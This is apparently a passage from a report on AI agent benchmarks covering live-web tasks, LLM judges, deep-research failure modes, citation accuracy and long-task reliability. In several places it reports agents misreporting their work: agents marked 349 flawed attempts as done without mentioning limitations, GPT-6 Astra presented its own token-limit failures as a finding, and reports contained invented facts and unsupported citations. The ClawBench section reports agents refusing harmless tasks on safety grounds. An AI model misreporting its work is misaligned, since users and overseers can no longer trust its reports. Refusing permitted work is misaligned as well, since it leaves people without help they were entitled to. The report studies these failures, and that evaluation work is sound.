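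The new version is also harder, because it replaced easy questions and stopped agents from switching sites, so the 18-point drop doesn't measure how far OpenAI's figure was inflated. Emergence AI, which ran the study, competes with OpenAI in developing web agents. Still, the comparison shows how much a score can depend on details that developers often leave out of their reports.

Xue and colleagues had raised similar doubts in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). According to Akkil and colleagues, Xue's team found that automatic graders on WebVoyager disagreed with a human grader 20% to 40% of the time. Xue's team built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Their paper is now largely outdated as a guide to what agents can do, since the best system on Steel.dev's list scores 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web too.

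### When a language model is the judge

Most tests on live websites have a language model read the record of each run and pass or fail it, because an ordinary program can check whether a file contains the right number but can't easily decide whether a hotel suits a request. Researchers check the model's verdicts by comparing them with a person's. The simplest measure, the share of runs on which the two agree, can be badly misleading.

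*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 153 everyday online tasks, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and had a human reviewer also grade two agents' runs. The judge and the reviewer agreed on 93.46% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself and 84.97% of those by GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, however, the judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, the sum of the two, so they never passed the same run.

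Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, exposes this by correcting for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same number of passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For GPT-5.4's runs,

$$p_e = \frac{10 \times 13 + 143 \times 140}{153^2} = 0.861, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.850 - 0.861}{1 - 0.861} \approx -0.08.$$

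A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time, more often than the actual judge did. The judge and the reviewer both found that GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded, but they disagreed about which runs were successes.

The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. The model doesn't seem to have graded its own runs too leniently, since it passed 51 of them and the reviewer passed 53.

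Judges agree more closely with people when they check each requirement of a task separately. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared two judging methods on 120 runs that people had also graded. The judge that checked requirements separately had a kappa of 0.85 on whether the agent had met them all. The judge that gave each whole run a single verdict had a kappa of 0.51 and missed 30% of the successes, so a poor judge can make agents look worse as well as better.

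### Long tasks and real transactions

Odysseys, published in April 2026, has 200 long tasks on the live web. The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who described 2,380 stretches of their own browsing history as tasks. After discarding most of these as vague, impossible or otherwise unsuitable, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to join related ones into longer workflows. This produced 90 of the 200 tasks. The researchers wrote another 30, and a language model generated the other 80, with people reviewing and filtering its output.

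In one task of medium difficulty, a Canadian living in the United States is planning a trip to Japan. The agent must find out how to renew the traveler's passport, check the visa rules, read the travel advisories and compare insurance from two companies. In a harder task, the agent must plan a tour of all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of the tasks and averaged 81 steps per task. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 33.5%. Both models date from early 2026, and their successors would probably do better.

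Most Odysseys tasks involve finding and comparing information. ClawBench covers purchases, reservations, job applications and other tasks that change something on a site, across 144 live platforms. To test agents without placing real orders, Zhang and colleagues first had a person complete each task and identify the final request that the browser sends to the site. When an agent sends the same request, software copies its contents and blocks it.

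In the earlier eye test example, the agent would fill in the optician's real form and click "Confirm", but the optician would never receive the booking. The judge would compare the branch, day and time in the blocked request with what the person asked for. The researchers left out tasks that they couldn't safely stop this way, and tasks that require an identity check or a code sent to a phone.

Eight models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with 33.3%, at an average cost of $7.51 per task. Qwen 3.5 followed with 26.1%. Three of the eight also took part in Bechard and colleagues' comparison on business platforms, described earlier, where they did much better:

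| Model | ClawBench | Business platforms, with a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 73.4% |

In mid-November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still first in the ClawBench ranking on Steel.dev's site, and the top three entries all matched scores from the original study. The ranking is therefore of little use for judging newer models.

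ShellBench, a more recent test from November 2026 by the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, has 100 everyday tasks. The agent gets a short request and a realistic workspace of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents with leading models fail to finish four tasks in ten on average.

A widely reported study of browsing agents by Decodo, a company that sells proxy and web-data services, is much weaker evidence. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reported that none of 45 agents had scored the full 20 points. According to Lagonsin (2026) in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, the researchers first scored how clearly each vendor's public documents described ten functions, then tested selected claims.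 An agent could therefore lose points because its documentation was poor. Purchases scored lowest, averaging 0.43 out of 2. This low score fits the ClawBench results but may also partly reflect the documentation.

### From findings to finished work

Requests often require more than finding the right information. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) measures whether an agent delivers something the user can act on. Its 77 requests include finding a bag under $75 for a full day's hiking and recommending one to three studio flats that meet a budget. The requests have conditions for success but no fixed answer, so two agents can recommend different flats and both pass.

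Grading takes three steps. A program checks whatever it can calculate, such as whether the monthly costs add up. A language model then opens the pages the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims. Finally, a judge uses those findings to score each part of the work from 1 to 5. A task passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The judge's scores agreed with people's scores about as well as people's scores agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.63, against 0.64).

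The researchers tested 23 combinations of agent and model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 1,771 runs, the pass rate was 32.30%. With more computation, GPT-6 Sol's pass rate rose from 29.87% at low effort to 45.45% at maximum effort. Because there were only 77 tasks, the leaders' true pass rates could plausibly be 11 points higher or lower than their scores, so small differences near the top mean little.

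Even the best agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. Cheaper agents also left out files, ignored the required format and overlooked needs the user had not stated.

Scores on live websites also depend on when the runs are graded. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same runs, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. Prices and availability on the cited pages had changed in the meantime. New runs made a month later showed no such decline.

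In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 tasks that required them to turn what they found into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office programs. One task called for a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds, with a dark orange title, five sections with a source for each, pictures on the right and citations at the lower left. The best agent fully succeeded on fewer than 3% of tasks, although its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%. Mistakes in the visual steps often made a document unusable even when the agent got more than half of the other steps right.

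The 3% figure probably exaggerates how badly the agents did. The video game task alone has 22 separate checks, and the grading programs agreed with an expert on only 82% of individual checks in a sample. If a program wrongly failed just 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, a flawless deck would pass all 22 with a probability of only

$$0.95^{22} \approx 32\%.$$

If 10% are wrongly failed, the figure drops to about 10%. The researchers had corrected each program until it accepted a model document made by a person, but it might still reject a different good one. The partial scores and the descriptions of unusable documents are better evidence of weakness than the near-zero success rate.

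Operating office software is no longer the main obstacle for agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent starts with a short brief and the files it needs, and works only from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, with partial credit. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. The company tried to make the test harder but couldn't find fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use.

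These tasks require much less research and judgment than a presentation from scratch, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. A high average can also hide errors that users would miss if they relied on the agent's own report. Across all the models tested on these tasks, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

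### Work held to an employee's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

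Some mistakes would be easy to miss in a polished report. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still made a chart so crowded that it was hard to understand.

The next round, in November, covered six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the lower contractor standard when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

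Epoch's choice of tasks makes a result of zero more likely. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes every task that agents master, agents will always seem unable to do the ones that remain. The result shows that plenty of work remains for people, but it doesn't rule out agents replacing some of it.

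Scores on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects described earlier, suggest that this gap is closing quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, almost twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Better harnesses account for some of the rise since the first results. Even with Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%, a client would have turned down more than half of the projects.

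### Strict grading and blocked access

Someone who trusts the high scores could argue that the newer tests are unfair, because several count a task as failed if the agent misses a single requirement, and some do so if a website blocks the agent.

The results from Odysseys make it possible to check how much strict grading matters. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average, and all of them in 44.5% of the tasks. In the remaining tasks, it therefore met an average of

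$$\frac{68.9 - 44.5}{100 - 44.5} \approx 44\%$$

of the requirements. The same calculation for the other models from Anthropic and OpenAI gives:

| Model | Requirements met, all tasks | Tasks with every requirement met | Requirements met, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 31% |

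The agents typically left more than half of a failed task undone, so strict grading isn't the main problem. If it were, most failed runs would be near misses, and the last column would be close to 80% or 90%. *EverydayBench* doesn't require a perfect result, and the best agents still failed almost half of its tasks. The objection to strict grading is much stronger for *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, where one wrong verdict among dozens can fail a good document.

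Whether partial credit is fair also depends on the task. If an agent gives a traveller everything except one insurance quote, the traveller can look that up in a few minutes. But an eye test booked for the wrong day is useless, even if the agent chose the right branch and spelled the name correctly.

Blocked access probably matters most on ClawBench. Zhang and colleagues found that sites often stopped agents with checks for automated visitors, and that agents revealed they were automated by typing unnaturally and not moving the mouse as a person would. Some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, and others stopped before the final step.

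The model rankings also suggest that ClawBench scores reflect more than ability. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the business platforms but had only a fifth of Sonnet's success rate on ClawBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 9.8%, finished behind two smaller and cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash (19.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (18.3%). Refusals, or a poor fit between some models and the shared harness, would explain these results better than a lack of skill.

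Limited access explains less of the shortfall in other benchmarks. *Odysseys* screened out tasks in the browsing histories that required a login. *EverydayBench* records a claim as unverified, not false, if the grader can't open the cited page. Better access wouldn't prevent an agent from misreading a page, overstating a source or crowding a chart.

On ClawBench, by contrast, a person had completed every task in the same recording set-up, so the sites admitted people but blocked visitors that behaved like machines. A more capable model might get past some of these checks, but a website's owner may have good reasons for them, such as stopping bots from buying up concert tickets. An optician that wants bookings from agents could instead offer them a programming interface or let them through the checks, and today's models might then succeed more often without further training.

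## Why do long searches end in wrong answers?

When a long search ends in a wrong answer, it is usually because the agent never found the page it needed, or found it but overlooked or misread it. Searching longer seldom fixes either problem. Agents find most of their useful evidence early, and failed runs are typically about twice as long as successful ones. Reports can also omit items, contain invented details or cite pages that don't support the text.

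### A collection with known evidence

When an agent fails on the open web, it is hard to tell whether the search engine ranked the right page too low, the agent wrote poor queries, or the agent had the page and misused it. *BrowseComp-Plus* makes these causes easier to separate. It replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and people have labeled the ones that support each answer.

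To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question and its answer, and had it look for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and searching for replacements for inadequate ones. Of the 1,266 original questions, 830 passed. On average, each has 6.1 supporting documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer or enough information to work it out. The researchers also added about 76 distracting documents per question, found by searching the web with simpler versions of the question.

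The researchers could change the search engine while keeping everything else, including the agent, fixed. They replaced BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares texts by meaning. GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, so about a third of its errors disappeared, and it needed slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question instead of 23.2). Claude Opus 4's score more than doubled, from 15.5% to 36.1%.

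Much of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 14.6% of the questions with BM25, 35.4% with the better search engine, and 93.5% when given all the supporting documents. The gap between searching and having the documents overstates the effect of poor searching, because giving the model the right documents also removes the misleading ones. Still, the model could usually work out the answer once it had the evidence.

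A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, and it always contains the answer. Adding millions of ordinary web pages lowered the accuracy of a weak agent, Qwen3-32B, from 10.4% to 7.1%. The researchers did not repeat this test with a strong agent. *CORE* (2026) describes a newer variant with 553 million documents, which keeps only the questions those documents fully support.

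### Evidence never found, or found and misused

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the labels to find where agents go wrong. It tested six open-weight agents on all 830 questions. Every agent ran in the same harness with the better search engine, and had up to 128 turns or 150 minutes per question.

The failed runs fall into two groups. In runs with a retrieval gap, the agent's searches never returned a document containing the answer. In runs with a utilization gap, the searches returned at least one such document, but the agent still gave a wrong answer or none.

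The earlier question about the novelist and her brother, the painter Daniel Orme, illustrates both gaps. The right answer, 1985, is in a museum catalogue. An agent that checks one novelist after another and never reaches Orme has a retrieval gap, and so does one that finds Orme's gallery but answers 1987 without ever finding the catalogue. An agent that answers 1987 even though the catalogue appeared in its search results has a utilization gap. Better queries could help the first two agents, but the third already has the information it needs.

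| Agent | Correct | Answer documents found | Median searches | Median context (tokens) | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86,000 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84,000 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66,000 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72,000 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68,000 | 16.5% |
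| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52,000 | 9.8% |

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors in five of the six agents. In most of these gaps, the agent had found none of the supporting documents, including those for intermediate clues. The typical failure was therefore a search that went in the wrong direction from the start.

Kimi K2.6 was the exception, because utilization gaps accounted for 52.0% of its errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of Kimi K2.6, but most of its errors came from retrieval gaps, so agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different fixes.

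These figures count runs that gave no answer as errors, and many of those runs ended because the context overflowed. Counting only runs that gave a wrong answer, retrieval gaps fall from 56.9% to 39.0% of errors for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6. So when either agent gives a wrong answer, its search results usually included a document with the right one.

Some utilization gaps may be less serious than they look. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that for three of the agents, 18% to 20% of wrong answers differed from the right one only in format or small details, so rewording would correct them. The true share is probably smaller, because they identified these cases by comparing the letters and digits in the two answers. By that measure, "1987" and "1985" are 75% alike, which is enough to count as a difference in format.

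### Why more searching doesn't help

Across the six agents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the share of supporting documents an agent had found after 25 searches. The correlation was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight line and 0 is no linear relationship. The correlation between accuracy and the amount of context used was only 0.16.

Six data points are very few, and the second figure is sensitive to the choice of average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used each agent's mean context. With the medians in the table above, the correlation is −0.81, meaning that the more accurate agents tended to use less context. Neither version suggests that reading more text makes an agent more accurate, but the exact numbers shouldn't be expected to hold for other agents.

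Comparing agents on the same questions gives stronger evidence, because it rules out the possibility that some agents faced easier ones. On 366 questions, some agents found a document labelled as containing the answer and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. The 2.2% also suggests that few unlabelled documents contained the answers, because otherwise agents would have succeeded more often without finding a labelled one.

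Finding more of the answer documents accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. The rest must have other causes, such as reading the evidence more carefully. This comparison can't fully separate searching from general ability, since a model that knows more about a subject may also write better queries.

Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches returned no supporting document that the agent hadn't already seen. The first five searches produced about half of what the agents found in their first 25. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but the extra searches rarely turned up the missing evidence. Long searches are probably more a result of failure than a cause of it, because an agent that has found the answer can stop.

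The pattern also appeared on the open web. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with a live search service. GLM 5.1 scored highest, at 64.0%, with the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 calls per question and scored 61.5%. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68% to 88% of errors, but this result is less certain because there were no human labels, and a language model had to judge whether each agent had gathered enough evidence.

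The leading models now answer over 90% of BrowseComp questions correctly. If they nearly always find the evidence they need, misusing it may account for a larger share of their errors than it did for earlier models.

### Writing better queries

All six agents used the same search engine, but they found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the answer documents, so the difference must come largely from their queries. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, followed one query with a nearly identical one 5.0% of the time, while GLM 5.1 almost never did. Weak agents tried a completely new angle about as often as strong ones, so success depended on whether the new query found anything.

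No single way of searching always worked best. Kimi K2.6 usually tried many ideas, while GLM 5.1 settled on a candidate and checked it. One task was to identify the author of an article. GLM 5.1 narrowed its search to the author in 19 turns, but Kimi K2.6 kept guessing for 90 turns and never found the name. Another task was to name the official bird of a state described in the question. Kimi K2.6 went through possible states and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away every clue that didn't fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

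An agent can learn to write better queries without retraining. *FINDER* (2026) describes a method in which the agent practises on questions with known answers and receives written lessons about the stage where it failed. Lessons about queries draw on how the agent's own search engine responds. The method raised accuracy by 3.7 to 19.2 percentage points across four models, and extra searching didn't explain the gains. General advice also raised accuracy but didn't reliably fix the weakness that had caused an agent's failures.

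The main difficulty is getting practice questions with correct answers. This is feasible for a company whose staff search the same archive every day, but harder for a general assistant. The analysis of which weaknesses the lessons fixed also relies on a single language model's judgment.

### Knowing when to stop

Since agents find useful evidence early, the simplest remedy is to limit the number of searches. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a cap of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a cap of 40 would keep 97% or more. An agent that answers 70% of questions correctly would score between 60% and 65% with a cap of 20.

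Even that estimate is optimistic, because it counts a correct answer as kept if the agent had seen at least one document containing it by the 20th search. The agent might not have given that answer if it had stopped there. In the novelist example, it might have seen the museum catalogue but still needed several more searches to confirm that Orme was the right painter. The savings are also limited, because the typical run of GLM 5.1 already ends after 14 searches.

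A better rule for when to stop would depend on what the agent has found. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, interrupted seven agents at each step and asked for an answer, without letting this affect the rest of the run. Most came close to their final accuracy after several steps and gained little from continuing. In one example run, the answer was available after 8 steps, but the agent took 23. Two agents, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, improved more gradually, so stopping early would have reduced their accuracy more.

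The researchers then built a controller that monitors each run. One of its signals is coverage, the extent to which the evidence satisfies the question's criteria. If the question has $M$ criteria, the coverage at step $t$ is

$$\text{Cov}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i(t),$$

where $w_i(t)$ is 1 for a criterion that the evidence fully covers, 0.5 for one it partly covers and 0 for the rest. If an agent has confirmed three of the five criteria in the novelist question and partly confirmed a fourth, its coverage is 0.7. Another signal is novelty, the share of the latest search results that the agent hasn't seen before. The controller also measures how much each query differs from the previous one and whether it still relates to the original question. Based on these signals, it lets the agent continue, suggests a change of direction, or tells it to answer.

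On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller saved an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by 3% on average and by up to 10%. The accuracy gains are modest, but the fixed cap would lower accuracy. The ability to redirect a search probably matters too, because between 48% and 64% of the failed runs in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' study never found a document with the answer. Stopping those runs sooner would save money but wouldn't make the answers right. Ideally, such a run would end in "I don't know", but the usual training gives agents an incentive to guess.

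### Lists with missing and extra items

Deciding when to stop is harder if the answer is a list, because finding one correct item doesn't show how many remain. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 questions in 17 fields. Most of these questions need a complete set of answers. In one, the agent must list every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

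Google's Gemini Deep Research agent did best. Its average $F_1$, the measure that combines precision and recall, was 81.9%, but it gave exactly the right answer to only 66.1% of the questions. Its other answers failed in different ways:

- In 10.3% of cases, it found every correct item but added wrong ones.
- In 9.9%, it gave no correct item at all.
- In the remaining 13.7%, it found some of the correct items but not all.

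An agent can therefore stop too early and miss obscure items, or search for too long and start to add items that almost fit, or guesses in case they are right. Telling agents to search for longer would reduce the first error but probably increase the second.

In the examples, agents also stopped for poor reasons. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently contained the airport punctuality data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same file but looked for the data elsewhere and got part of the answer. On another question, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but failed to remove those who had held a certain professorship.

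The Gemini agent's rate of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. If these figures count a question as solved when any attempt is right, a user would still need a way to recognise the right answer. Eight attempts also cost about eight times as much as one.

The systems in this study date from late 2025, and scores have risen since. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3 on the same test, apparently also an $F_1$ score. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0, while Gupta and colleagues reported 40.2 for the same model, so the harness must account for much of the difference between published scores.

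### Invented content in reports

A report can fail even when the agent finds good evidence, because the agent also has to select, combine and explain it. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) introduces FINDER, a test unrelated to the training method of the same name, and DEFT, a classification of failures. FINDER has 100 research tasks and 419 checklists, with three to five checklists per task.

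To create the classification, the researchers collected about 1,000 reports from commercial and open agents. Five language models described what had gone wrong, and the researchers merged the descriptions into 14 types of failure. Human experts labelled samples of the reports to refine the definitions. The six most common types made up about three-quarters of all failures:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
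|---|---|
| Inventing facts, methods or references that sound professional | 19.0% |
| Gathering too little outside information | 16.3% |
| Analysing the subject too superficially | 11.1% |
| Departing from the requested content or format | 10.7% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 10.6% |
| Failing to cross-check important or conflicting facts | 8.7% |

The 19.0% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how many reports contained inventions. The shares also combine results from very different systems, all from 2025, which makes them a poor guide to any current product. On a 100-point scale for avoiding failures in the writing stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 89.8 and Kimi K2 scored 20.3. The categories themselves seem clear enough to use, because a language model's labels matched those of human experts well in samples from two agents.

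Invented content tended to appear alongside poor retrieval. Agents may therefore be filling gaps in their evidence with plausible text, just as a search agent guesses when its searches find nothing. The researchers recommend requiring agents to check critical facts before they finish, but did not test this.

### Citations that don't support the text

Citations should make invented claims easier to catch, but only if the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to sources that don't exist from references to real sources that don't support the text. A reader can find the first problem by clicking the link, but has to read the page to find the second.

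*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) measured both problems in reports by 14 models. A program extracted each claim and its citation, tried the link and retrieved the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

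The researchers also varied the number of tool calls that two models could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop from 2 tool calls to 150 was 42 percentage points, while the links and topics remained almost as good. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. That is plausible, but a report based on two tool calls may also make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support.

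The method may also exaggerate the problem. If several sentences without citations come before a sentence with one, the program applies the citation to all of them, even if the model meant it only for the last. When the judge is uncertain about a claim, it counts the claim as unsupported. Each model was probably tested on only about 30 of the study's 130 research questions, because the share on which it produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth.

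Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that citation accuracy on an earlier test, DeepResearch Bench, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality. So the true citation accuracy of a given product is uncertain, but in most of these measurements enough citations fail that a working link to a relevant page doesn't prove the claim it's cited for.

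A better search engine can help here too. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, 71.8% of GPT-5's citations pointed to a supporting document when it searched with BM25, compared with 83.4% when it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This measure is more lenient than Onweller and colleagues' because the document only has to support some part of the answer, not a particular sentence.

### Checking the work separately

Catching utilization gaps and inventions requires checking the evidence, and an agent that has already settled on an answer may not check it fairly. GLM 5.1 explained away each clue that didn't fit its answer, a Himalayan bird. Choosing between independent attempts could catch such errors. Out of 830 questions, Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for GLM 5.1 alone.

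MiroThinker-H1, from the company MiroMind, adds two kinds of verification to an existing agent, MiroThinker-1.7. During the search, a local verifier prompts the agent to consider other actions and gather feedback before following its first idea. A global verifier reviews whole attempts. It organises the evidence behind each answer, sends the agent back if the evidence is incomplete, and selects the answer with the best support. This approach relies on answers often being easier to check than to find.

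MiroMind tested the local verifier alone on 295 BrowseComp questions that the original agent often failed. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211, including restarts. A check can therefore save work if it stops an agent from following a bad idea for hundreds of steps. The gain would be smaller on a fair sample, because choosing questions that the original agent often failed makes its replacement look better.

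On all of BrowseComp, the complete system scored 88.2%, up from 74.0%. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* attributes this 14.2-point gain to the local verifier in one place and to the global verifier in another, so the contribution of each is unclear. The system needed 16 times the basic amount of computation to score 85.9% and 64 times to score 88.2%, so quadrupling the computation removed about one in six of the remaining errors. MiroMind didn't compare the system with a simple vote among the same number of ordinary attempts, which might have achieved part of the gain.

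The benefit of verification was much smaller for longer answers:

| Test | What the agent delivers | MiroThinker-1.7 | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | A short answer | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSearchQA | Mostly lists | 72.1 | 80.6 |
| Factual accuracy of 50 reports | A long report | 78.5 | 79.1 |

The three scores measure different things, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But a verifier can reject a short answer as a whole because it is either right or wrong. A report may contain a hundred claims, and the attempt with the best evidence overall can still include several false ones. Fixing those would require checking each claim against its source, which readers currently have to do themselves by following the citations.

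## Why does reliability matter more as tasks get longer?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result, so an error rate too small to notice over ten steps can decide the outcome over a hundred. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, every step must succeed, and each one succeeds with probability $p$ however the others went. The chance of completing the task is then

$$P = p^{\,n}.$$

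| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right perform similarly on short tasks, but over 100 steps the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds. Tasks this long are already common. The best model in *Odysseys* averaged 81 steps per task, and OSWorld 2.0 allows up to 500 actions. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets an agent do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

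### Errors that don't end the task

In the formula, a single error makes the whole task fail, but agents can recover from many errors. A search agent that writes a useless query loses a little time and writes another. In the runs that Liu, Zhu and colleagues examined, most searches found nothing new, yet the better agents still answered most questions correctly. If only 20 of a task's 100 steps are essential, an agent with 99% success per step completes the task 82% of the time.

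Agents can also repair their errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage:

$$1 - 0.01 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.999.$$

The agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, as if it had made a tenth as many errors in the first place.

Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read samples of failed runs by two OpenAI models. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

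Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full and trace each failure to its origin. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. The sample leaves out every run in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often agents repair errors.

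A checker helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the agent. Two checkers that each catch 90% of errors would together let through only 1% if their misses were independent. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together.

### Measuring length in human time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one typed command can do the work of twenty clicks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

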